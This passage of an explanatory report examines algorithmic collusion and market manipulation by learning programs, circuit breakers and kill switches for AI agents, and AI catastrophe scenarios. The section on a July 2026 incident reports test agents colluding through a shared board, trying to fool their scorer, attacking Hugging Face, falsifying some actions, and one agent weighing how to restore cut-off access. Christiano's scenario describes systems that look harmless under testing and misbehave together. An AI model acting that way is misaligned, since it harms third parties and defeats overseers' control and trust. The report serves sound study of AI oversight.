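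If the software just estimated demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The delay also suggests that the programs were learning, although the owners may have taken a year to learn how to use them. The researchers could not examine the programs' code or predictions, so the test gives only a probable answer.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. The two booksellers on Amazon both asked for millions of dollars, but one seller's program undercut the other's every day and nobody made a profit.

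### One outcome with two explanations

Collusive profits can even arise without strategic behaviour. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced informed speculators in a simulated market with programs that learn by trial and error. Speculators who receive the same news compete away each other's profits if they all trade on it aggressively, whereas a cartel would trade less and earn more. The programs reached profits above the competitive level in two different ways, both without communicating.

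*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains how the result depended on noise, the random trading that hides what the speculators are doing. When noise was low, each program held back because it had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively too. When noise was high, the programs held back because chance losses had taught them to avoid aggressive trades, much like the hot stove effect in the simulated fund. At moderate levels of noise, there was no collusion.

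Goldstein calls the low-noise behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise behaviour "artificial stupidity". A program showing the first would trade more if it expected no reaction from the others, while a program showing the second would not change its trading. The two can produce similar profits, so a regulator who saw only profits could not tell them apart.

In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices carried less information. Programs that restrain their trading to protect their profits may therefore make a market more vulnerable to accidental cascades.

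### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs in that experiment reacted to past results. In a follow-up study by the same three researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs also had a planning module that predicted how today's trade would change tomorrow's market. The study reports that these programs learned to exploit trend-followers, investors who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

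A made-up example shows how this can pay. A share trades at $100, and informed speculators learn that it is really worth $104:

1. They buy until the price reaches $106, paying an average of $103.
2. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, which lifts the price to $110.
3. The speculators sell everything as the price falls back from $110 to $104, for an average of $107.

The speculators made $4 a share. The trend-followers paid an average of $108 for shares worth $104. Without trend-followers, every share bought above $104 would have lost money, so a speculator who expected their own buying to have no effect on trend-followers would have stopped buying at $104.

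Several speculators have to act together to do this, and Dou identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far above the asset's true value, each speculator gains by selling before the others, so the plan tends to fail just as it becomes profitable. It is also difficult to punish a speculator who fails to do its part early on, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little to withhold. The programs overcame both obstacles with rules that based their next trades on how the price had moved. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles, or the equivalent falls, and made the market more fragile.

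Dou writes that the programs coordinated "without communication or shared intent". This is compatible with strategic intent as defined here, because each program chose its trades for their effect on other traders. None had an agreement with the rest, and their owners may have asked only for profit.

Goldstein argues that such experiments are a credible guide to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of error but does not make the simulated market realistic. Real trend-followers may give up after repeated losses, and a real speculator competes with many firms whose programs differ from its own. The study shows that planning programs can discover manipulation without instruction, but not how often manipulation would be worthwhile.

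In this kind of episode, speculators deliberately trigger a price rise and exploit it. The trend-followers' part is an ordinary cascade, since each buys because the price has risen. An investigator who interviewed only the trend-followers would therefore find no manipulation.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal system, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents'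 written reasoning.

The behaviour spread much as errors do through a network of agents. The main message board began late on 8 July with one agent's request for help. It had posts from 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six. The number grew as OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Early on 11 July one agent reported a weakness at Hugging Face, and the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

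The agents also acted on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they looked for a general method of fooling the test's automated scorer. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, yet they kept looking for ways around the check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about the scorer.

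But the activity was also directed at a goal. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and many recipients delegated parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. These actions clearly fail the test, because an assignment has no purpose apart from its effect on another agent, and an agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to risk it.

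The answer is less clear for the hundreds that joined later. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they generally tended to help their peers. Some may also have expected to learn something useful for their own task, and so might have joined even if it had helped nobody else.

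The high participation is less surprising because the agents involved had much in common. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all had tasks from the same test. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

The incident is probably best described as an attack that recruited its participants through a cascade. It began with a request for help, and nothing suggests that the agent that sent it intended an attack. The cascade spread partly because agents acted strategically. By 11 July the agents were using a large, self-organised group for a purpose that nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

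Directed activity changes what a measure like a trading halt can achieve, because agents, unlike a falling price, can look for a way around it. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one remaining agent considered in its reasoning how to restore it, while another concluded that it should wait. Most of the activity had ended by then, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them.

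The transcripts are far better evidence of purpose than investigators had for any of the market cases. However, the investigators of this incident could not read them all and relied heavily on AI agents, built on one of the two models involved, to analyse them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, though apparently only in small tests. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "colluding", when applied to AI agents, describe a pattern of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent. The test for transmission still applies, because it depends on how behaviour would change and not on what the agents understand.

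### Evidence, liability and remedy

To show an accidental cascade, an investigator needs to know what each system responded to. Showing intent requires other records. The case against Sarao depended on orders he had placed and then withdrawn, which would not have appeared in a record of completed trades. Tacit collusion shows up in how a program responds to a rival's price cut, so an investigator needs either the program itself or a long history of such cuts and the program's responses. For AI agents, the important records are messages, written reasoning and information about training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of AI incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

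Which laws apply also depends on intent. US law defines spoofing by the sender's intention to cancel the order before it trades, so prosecutors have to prove that intention. The SEC could fine Knight Capital over its controls without claiming that anyone there intended the erroneous trades.

Programs that learn to collude or manipulate fall between these cases. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before acting against collusion, and argues that this approach may have to change. The owner of such a program may have intended only to make money, and the program itself cannot be prosecuted.

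A law could instead focus on effects. The European Union's market abuse rules already do this to some extent, since an order that gives a misleading signal can count as manipulation without proof of intent. But a law that treated unusually high profits as collusion would also penalise a firm whose program was merely bad at learning. It might be fairer to require firms to test programs against one another before using them, and to keep the results. Like the rule that Knight broke, this requirement would concern a firm's precautions.

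The remedies also differ. Punishing a spoofer deters others, but no penalty would have changed how the fund company's program responded to volume. Accidental cascades call for slower reactions, more varied settings or limits on each system. Slower price changes would also weaken collusion. In the petrol example, a station whose rival took a week to respond would earn €1,050 that week by undercutting, compared with €700 at the high price. More live price data would help firms notice errors, but it would also let colluding programs detect a price cut sooner.

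People usually have to respond before they know which kind of event they are facing. On 6 May 2010, share dealers could not tell whether their data were correct. The regulators' staff published their account almost five months later without naming Sarao, and the charges against him came almost five years after the crash. A trader who saw the false tweet in 2013 had seconds to decide whether to believe it. People with the authority to pause a system must therefore be able to do so without a finding of intent. The finding becomes useful afterwards, when people decide whether it is safe to restart. They need to know that the fault has gone and, if the event was an attack, that the attacker can't simply repeat it.

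### When accidents invite attacks

A system that can collapse by accident is also a good target for somebody who wants it to collapse, which is a serious objection to distinguishing accidents from attacks. In Kohli's formula, feedback enlarges a fall by the same factor whoever caused it. An attacker who wants a 5% fall has to push the price down by 4.7% at a gain of 0.06, as in the harshest version of the simulation, but by only 2.5% at a gain of 0.5 and 0.5% at a gain of 0.9. Lowering the gain therefore protects against both accidents and attacks.

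An attacker can wait for a thin market or a night of planned maintenance, whereas accidental faults happen at random, usually when there are plenty of buyers or spare servers. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a given disturbance has a 2% chance of becoming a large cascade, a single accident will probably pass unnoticed, but an attacker who causes the disturbance a hundred times has an 87% chance of setting off at least one large cascade. A long record without serious accidents is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand an attack.

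Incentives differ too. Knight Capital lost money through its own fault, so it had every reason to prevent another. Sarao made at least $12.8 million from his scheme, and a hostile state might accept a loss to cause damage. Owners can be expected to fix faults that cost them money, but they have less reason to fix weaknesses that cost other people money, and attackers will look for those weaknesses.

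Reducing the gain deserves priority because it helps whatever the cause, and owners can do it without waiting years for a court to establish intent. Investigators still need to look for intent, though. If they had treated Sarao's orders as one more disturbance for the market to absorb, he could have gone on placing them.

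## Circuit breakers, delays and kill switches

Some safeguards work without anyone first diagnosing a fault. A circuit breaker automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a limit, and a kill switch stops one system or a whole class of systems outright. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, so most of the evidence comes from share markets. In late 2026, central banks were still asking whether AI agents need similar safeguards.

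### The brakes in share markets

US exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close. Falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Until 2013 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less than that in the crash of 6 May 2010. The S&P 500 fell by 8.58% that afternoon, so the present rule would have stopped trading before the index reached its low.

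Individual shares have price bands, which keep trades in most large companies' shares within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and trades in most smaller companies' shares within 10%. The bands are wider for very low-priced shares and, for large companies, in the last 25 minutes of the day. If the lowest price any seller asks stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. The same happens if the highest price any buyer offers stays at the top of the band for 15 seconds. These bands would have prevented large companies' shares from trading at one cent in 2010.

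A firm's pre-trade limits check each order before it is sent, and can reject one that is too large, is too far from the market price, or would take the firm beyond its permitted exposure. EU rules in force since 2018 also require trading firms to have a kill function, which cancels all their waiting orders at once. Another EU safeguard disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff turns it back on. Knight Capital's router would have reached any sensible limit of this kind within seconds.

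A few exchanges also slow orders down on purpose. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second, so that the fastest traders cannot exploit prices that are about to change. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a longer delay, which would replace continuous trading with auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second.

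### What each brake changes

How quickly a cascade does serious harm depends on the gain and the time per round. How far it spreads also depends on how many systems are connected.

| Brake | Main effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Inserts one very long round | The gain may be just as high when trading resumes |
| Price band | Lowers the gain by limiting how far prices can move | The band may rest on a distorted price |
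| Pre-trade limit | Lowers the gain by limiting one firm's reaction | Many firms may reach their limits together |
| Deliberate delay | Lengthens every round | Too short a delay gives people no useful time |
| Kill switch | Reduces the number of systems connected | The systems it removes may have been helping |

In the earlier example of a loop with the booksellers' gain and a round every 10 milliseconds, a disturbance grew a hundredfold in about 0.19 seconds. Passing every round through IEX's delay once would add only 0.007 seconds. Auctions every tenth of a second would increase the time to about two seconds, which is long enough for somebody to notice a problem but too short to decide what to do.

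A 15-minute halt gives people much more time to respond, but only once. If nothing changes during the halt, the disturbance continues afterwards at the same pace. The halt has to weaken the feedback driving the disturbance, for example by giving buyers time to return or firms time to correct faulty data.

Disconnecting systems works differently. If the branching ratio is n and a kill switch disconnects a randomly chosen share s of the systems, the ratio falls to n × (1 − s). To bring it below 1, the switch must reach more than

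1 − 1/n

of the systems. At a branching ratio of 1.2 that is 17% of them, and at 5 it is 80%. Knowing which systems matter most can reduce the number considerably.

### Funds without a reliable price, 24 August 2015

The hardest test of price bands came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. One large fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40%, several times the fall in the index.

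Arbitrage normally keeps the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds, but arbitrageurs need current prices for those shares and must be able to trade them. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late and trading in others was paused, so traders had to guess what the funds were worth. When trading in a fund was itself paused, nobody could buy it even if it was obviously underpriced.

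The bands could also slow a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 falls to $60 in a bad opening and each reopening starts from the last price. With a 10% band, it can rise to $66 before the next pause, then to about $73 before the one after that. It would go through five pauses, totaling 25 minutes, before getting back to $100. The real reopening rules were more complicated, but some funds did go through repeated pauses while their prices were rising.

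The pauses cannot have caused the first falls, because a pause begins only after a price reaches the edge of its band. Late openings would have made the funds hard to value even without the pauses, and many investors had left orders to sell at any available price. A shortage of buyers therefore probably started the mispricing, and the pauses probably prolonged it in some funds. Nobody can say how the funds would have traded without them. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share, so that the permitted price range widens in steps until buyers and sellers can trade.

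### China's breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of trading, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m., which triggered a halt. About six minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7%. On 7 January it fell 5% in the first 15 minutes and was down 7% within two minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had made them worse through a "magnet effect", in which investors sell early because they fear that a halt is near.

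Suppose the index is down 6% and a trader needs to sell. She expects a price 0.5% better if she waits an hour, but she expects to lose another 3% by morning if a circuit breaker closes the market first. If the probability of a closure is q, waiting gains her 0.5% × (1 − q) on average and costs her 3% × q, so she should sell now if q is above one in seven. Her sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which raises q for everybody else. A fixed threshold can therefore strengthen the feedback between selling and falling prices just when it is supposed to stop a fall.

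The Chinese thresholds were badly placed if this effect is real. The fall that closed the market for the day was only two percentage points larger than the fall that triggered a short halt, compared with thirteen in the United States. Traders returning from the 15-minute halt knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next trading day.

But investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares also kept falling after the breaker was removed, and on 26 January the CSI 300 closed about 6% lower. Two days of trading are too few to tell how much of the selling came from fear of a halt.

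### Is there a magnet effect?

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed theoretically in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier and make prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, reached a similar result. In its model market, a circuit breaker increases volatility as the market nears the threshold and makes the market more likely to reach it.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues studied Taiwan, where each share had a daily price limit, and found in 2003 that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. If panic were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then traded again. In the United States, the 7% halt took effect on four days in March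 2020, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed those days found no significant magnet effect.

All such studies have difficulty isolating the effect of a price limit, because prices near a limit are usually already moving fast, and a fast fall may speed up with or without one. A convincing test needs to compare these falls with similar ones in a market that has no limit.

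The effect probably depends on what happens when the threshold is reached. Traders have good reason to hurry if the market will close, but little if it will only switch to an auction for a few minutes. This would explain why the Chinese breaker looks so much worse than the Spanish one, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

### Brakes for AI agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need automatic guardrails that could restrict or halt all trading if AI models malfunctioned badly enough to cause a crash. She compared them to the brakes markets already have and suggested that simulations could explore the idea. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* lists the measures as "under consideration", which makes them sound closer to becoming rules than they were.

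She argues for automatic brakes because she thinks it is unrealistic to have a human in the loop approve every action an agent takes. Firms have already started to let agents act without this approval. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

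The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, judged in November that AI agents still had a limited role in the most important functions. According to Business Quarter, it wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. One committee member, Jonathan Hall, warned the same month that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

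Market safeguards such as circuit breakers could be adapted to agents outside share trading. Suppose 50,000 customers have agents that look for the safest place to keep money, and after a worrying headline each agent moves £4,000 out of the same bank. The bank loses £200 million in deposits. A £5,000 limit on each agent would not catch this, because no single transfer is unusually large. Somebody has to monitor all the agents' combined withdrawals.

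With a tiered breaker, the bank might then delay further transfers by an hour once withdrawals passed £50 million, and hold them for a person to review once withdrawals passed £150 million. Most customers would hardly notice the delay, but it may badly hurt someone who is buying a house that afternoon. It is useful only if somebody uses the hour to find out whether the headline is true. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that legitimate agents could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

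A circuit breaker that watches prices or withdrawals would miss slower failures. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of AI risks among members from finance, technology and universities. The members distinguished contagion that unfolds within minutes of an outage from correlated errors that build up gradually and may become visible only when someone compares several firms. If twenty lenders' agents all slightly underestimate the same risk, the error may not trip a threshold at any one lender.

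Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The agents would then amplify market swings less, with no need to halt trading. However, a fund manager's duty is to her clients, and an agent that held falling shares for the good of the market could cost them money.

### What is binding and what is not

Existing trading rules cover AI agents to some extent. A price band applies to every order, whether a person, a simple program or a language model produced it.

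| Status in November 2026 | Brakes |
|---|---|
| In force | US market-wide halts and price bands; US brokers' pre-trade controls; kill functions at EU trading firms |
| Under study | Market-wide guardrails against faulty AI models |
| Suggested only | Breakers designed for particular high-risk AI systems; kill switches for consumers' agents; payment systems as a point of control |

In a reply to a parliamentary committee in April, the Bank of England rejected the charge that it is waiting to see what happens, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Its governor, Andrew Bailey, nevertheless wants rigorous testing before and after deployment to come ahead of regulation. He said in September that regulators should learn from incidents and near misses and then establish "credible points of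 intervention" (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026). *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) describes his position as a call for a kill switch.

The Chinese breaker shows the harm a badly chosen threshold can do, which is a reason to test first. But tests of single models won't reveal how strongly a feedback loop running through several firms amplifies shocks. The June minutes record a similar point, that testing for contagion may require firms to take part together.

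### Who may stop agents that many firms own

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by who governs them. An organisation that governs every agent can stop them all. When several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, so any mechanism for stopping every agent has to come from the shared rules. The open internet may have no central authority.

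Circuit breakers are most promising where agents share a marketplace. The agreement that admits an agent can also say when the operator may pause it, just as a broker accepts an exchange's halts by trading there. Without such an agreement, an operator who stops someone else's agent may be liable for the losses. However, an operator that earns a fee on each transaction has a reason to set the thresholds for a pause high.

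Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests using the financial system to control agents in the open. Agents that buy things need a means of payment, so payment systems could serve as chokepoints where somebody can monitor agents and cut them off. He describes this control as reversible, and a frozen account can be reopened. Such control would do little about an agent that causes harm without spending money, for example by writing false entries in a shared record.

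It is harder to decide who should have the authority to stop agents that act for consumers. The consortium's June discussion touched on kill switches for agents that drive customers' behaviour on a large scale. A bank that stops such an agent also stops its customer from moving money at a time when the bank wants to keep it.

### Knowing which agents to stop

To use a selective kill switch, operators must be able to identify the agents they want to switch off. Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm whether an agent trying to act in a customer's account has that customer's permission. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

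Even this may not be enough if the fault lies in one language model, because a market operator has to know which agents use that model, and a firm can change its supplier overnight. Good records matter because a switch may have to reach most of the agents. Suppose errors spread with a branching ratio of 2.14, as in the earlier example of agents with 20 readers per message. By the formula for disconnecting systems, the switch has to stop more than 53% of the agents to bring the ratio below 1. If all the agents have the fault but only half are registered, the ratio is still 1.07 after every registered agent has stopped.

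Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. An institution can do this without knowing who owns an agent or which model it uses, though it still has to tell agents from people. But the restriction blocks useful agents along with dangerous ones, and may encourage agents to pose as human customers.

### Half-finished tasks and restarts

An agent that stops in the middle of a task can leave its owner at risk of losing money. If it has bought a future but not yet sold the matching shares, its owner will lose money if the market falls. A kill function that cancels waiting orders also does not undo completed trades. If somebody had stopped Knight's router after ten minutes, the firm would probably still have owned hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of shares it did not want.

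In payments, shutting off a faulty agent can harm people who have nothing to do with it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that a kill switch could also impede payments across the financial system.

A gentler stop would block new tasks and let the agent finish or reverse those it had begun. This is safer when the agent is only overloaded. An agent that misunderstands its task should not be trusted to complete it, so someone has to write ordinary software in advance that can reverse the work without using the model. The consortium discussed a similar separation, which it calls an execution boundary, between a model's reasoning and the system's actions. A stop placed at that boundary works even when the model doesn't recognise the problem.

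The June minutes also describe a four-step approach to failures in unfamiliar AI systems: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, gather the minimum evidence for a diagnosis, and apply controls chosen in advance. A firm that follows these steps in order can't contain a failure until it has diagnosed it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. In a fast failure, the controls need to come before the diagnosis, at least in a mild form such as a spending limit.

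Operators also need a plan for restarting agents. If 10,000 agents that each handle six tasks an hour stop for an hour, 60,000 tasks may be waiting for them. Releasing all the tasks at once could overload the systems the agents depend on, much as waiting connections overwhelmed Microsoft's restarted servers. Agents should probably return in groups and first check whether each task still makes sense.

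### Gaming the threshold

Publishing a threshold lets honest firms know what to expect, but it also lets others know how far they can go without triggering it. If transfers of £5,000 or more face review, a firm can send two of £2,500 instead. An agent that learns by trial and error could discover this without being told, because only the smaller transfers go through.

Someone might also trigger a breaker on purpose. A trader who has bet on a fall may gain if a halt frightens other investors, and a bank's rival may gain if customers find their withdrawals delayed. The closer a market is to its threshold, the less it costs to trigger a halt.

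Secret or random thresholds make both tricks harder. They may also spread the magnet effect over a wider range of prices, since traders who don't know where the limit is have reason to worry about it all the time. It may be better to keep the threshold public and make the consequence of crossing it mild, as in the Spanish auctions. Limits on the hourly or daily total across all of an owner's agents are also harder to avoid than limits on single transactions, as long as the operator knows which agents share an owner.

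Members at the February meeting noted that agents may decide so quickly that they challenge kill switches and circuit breakers as well as human supervisors. A breaker that totals withdrawals once a minute can respond a minute late, whatever its threshold. In the bank example, if all 50,000 agents acted within that minute, the whole £200 million would be gone before the first step took effect.

### Where the pressure goes

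Halting trading in one market can move the selling to another. On 6 May 2010 the five-second halt covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. The US market-wide halts avoid this gap because they apply to shares, options and share-index futures together. China's circuit breaker did not apply abroad, so investors who could not sell in Shanghai could still sell futures on Chinese shares in Singapore.

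Agents would make such shifts easier. If a bank delays withdrawals, its customers' agents may sell shares instead, or empty accounts at other banks before those banks impose delays too. If a regulator stopped every agent built on one faulty model, the owners could give the same instructions to agents built on another.

A kill switch also removes buyers. If agents came to supply much of a market's liquidity, stopping them all during a fall would leave the remaining sellers with hardly anyone to trade with, as happened when share dealers' systems paused in 2010. A market-wide switch would then have to either halt all trading or block only orders that push the price further in the direction it is already moving. The second option keeps buyers in a falling market, but it stops investors who need to sell from doing so, and they might try to sell earlier next time.

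## Scenarios of accidental war and economic collapse

A market halt works because somebody has authority over every trader. Nobody has that authority over two hostile armies, and perhaps nobody would have it over a world economy of automated firms. This is why some writers expect a future cascade to end in catastrophe.

Definitions of a catastrophe vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) requires something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people, and reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. No market crash or computing outage described so far comes near any of these thresholds.

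### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", the military counterpart of a flash crash. He set out much of the reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and later in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The argument has six premises:

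1. Rival armies automate because the slower side expects to lose, even if its commanders would prefer to keep people in charge.
2. Each side hides its programs, so nobody can test how the opposing systems will react to each other.
3. One system makes a mistake or does something ambiguous, and the other side's system responds as if to an attack.
4. The responses provoke one another faster than leaders can follow.
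5. No outside authority can order a pause.
6. The damage is permanent.

None of these premises requires misaligned goals, meaning goals other than the ones people intended the system to pursue. Every weapon could act as its army programmed it to, just as the two booksellers' programs acted as they were programmed to.

The closest real incidents involved forces on the same side. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the human operator accepted the system's classification. The battery shot down the jet, killing its crew. A day later, another Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet after its operator, reacting to a false missile track, made the battery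 ready without realising that it would then fire automatically.

The cascade in the F-16 incident stopped after two steps, presumably because both crews soon learned that they were allies. Enemies would not have had that reason to stop. CNAS also credits the human operators with preventing further harm, because they took back control of the Patriots once they saw that something was wrong.

### Flash economy

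The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a fictional "flash economy" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A company releases free software for automated organisations that negotiate deals and earn a digital currency. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and people receive many cheap or free goods. Within a year the organisations are giving away 100,000 houses a day. In the second year they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the system and cannot stop it. It then uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

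The story assumes that automated firms outcompete slower ones and come to trade mainly with each other, so human customers no longer steer what they produce. It also assumes that free goods keep voters and courts from objecting until it is too late, and that the firms' real objectives, encoded in parameters that nobody can read, do not include keeping people alive.

The last assumption is that the firms are misaligned, though none of them has to intend harm. Without this assumption, the scenario is open to the objection that firms faithfully serving their owners would be just as automated and efficient, but would protect the air their owners need to breathe.

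Shared resources partly explain how firms loyal to their owners could still harm them. Suppose a thousand firms draw on the same groundwater. Pumping one more unit earns a firm €10 and does €100 of damage, spread equally over the owners of all the firms. The firm's own owner bears only 10 cents of the damage, so even a perfectly loyal firm pumps. But governments have long used quotas and taxes to limit this kind of damage, so the scenario also needs a reason why they fail. Critch suggests one in another version, where countries with strict rules fall behind and relax them.

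The story depends less on speed than its name suggests. Each factory gives rise to five more a day, so one factory would become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials, but real factories need steel, power and transport. Critch takes no position on the pace and also tells slower versions that end the same way. In all the versions, competitive pressure removes people from the economy, whichever jobs go first. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues if one participant drops out because another takes over its role.

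Interaction among agents could be enough to cause a milder kind of collapse. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay at Schneier on Security, describes a scenario in which millions or billions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", produce something like a flash crash well beyond the financial system. This scenario is closer than Critch's to the cases in markets and computing, but it lacks the part of Critch's story that makes the harm permanent.

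### Correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, described a breakdown of many systems at once in the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI by trying out huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeping the ones that score well. He argued that a system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance would bring it more work and trust. Testing whether systems seem harmless would favour the ones that are best at seeming harmless.

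Meanwhile, society comes to depend on these systems. Some fail badly from time to time, and people fix the faults. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would lead them to pay for stronger protection.

Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts some of the AI systems. Their failures create conditions the others were not trained for, so they fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. The influence-seeking systems now have less reason to behave well, because nobody will be able to punish them afterwards.

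That last step resembles the simulated run on a fund. A system that misbehaves alone gets shut down, but it may not be if thousands of others misbehave at the same time. Each system could therefore wait until it expects the others to fail, without exchanging any messages. Under the earlier test for intent, this would count as predicting the others' behaviour, not trying to change it.

Christiano distinguishes this scenario from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. So the loss is permanent only if the systems have misaligned goals, although the initial breakdown can happen without them. He writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is limited evidence on this question,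 because nothing suggests that the agents sought lasting power.

| Scenario | Does it need misaligned goals? | Does it need fast interaction? | What would make the harm permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash war | No | Yes, in Scharre's version | Deaths and destruction |
| Flash economy | Yes, in Critch's version | No, since slower versions end the same way | Production that people cannot stop |
| Correlated automation failure | Only for the permanent loss of control | Failures must outpace repair | Dependence on machines, and influence-seeking systems that remain |

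### Damage that nobody can cancel

Exchanges were able to cancel the most absurd trades of the May 2010 flash crash. A missile strike cannot be undone, so a cascade in war could be much shorter than one in a market and still do more harm.

Economic damage is only partly reversible. A share price can return to its old level in minutes, but its recovery does not reopen a bankrupt firm, and a patient whose operation was cancelled may not get better in the meantime. Computing services can also take far longer to recover than the original fault lasted, as the Amazon Web Services outage showed. To kill millions, an economic cascade would have to interrupt food, power or medicine for weeks over a large area, with no way to supply them manually. That risk depends more on how heavily these supplies rely on the failed systems than on how fast the failure spreads.

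Damage can be permanent without being existential. A war could kill tens of millions of people and leave a world that eventually rebuilds. Critch describes a flash war in which everyone dies, but he simply states that outcome, which is an extra premise that would need its own argument.

### No referee, and no trusted telephone

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that armies should learn from the safeguards that markets adopted after 2010. An army can put limits on its own systems, but it may be destroyed if it pauses them and its enemy does not. A trader loses little in a trading halt because the exchange stops everyone at once.

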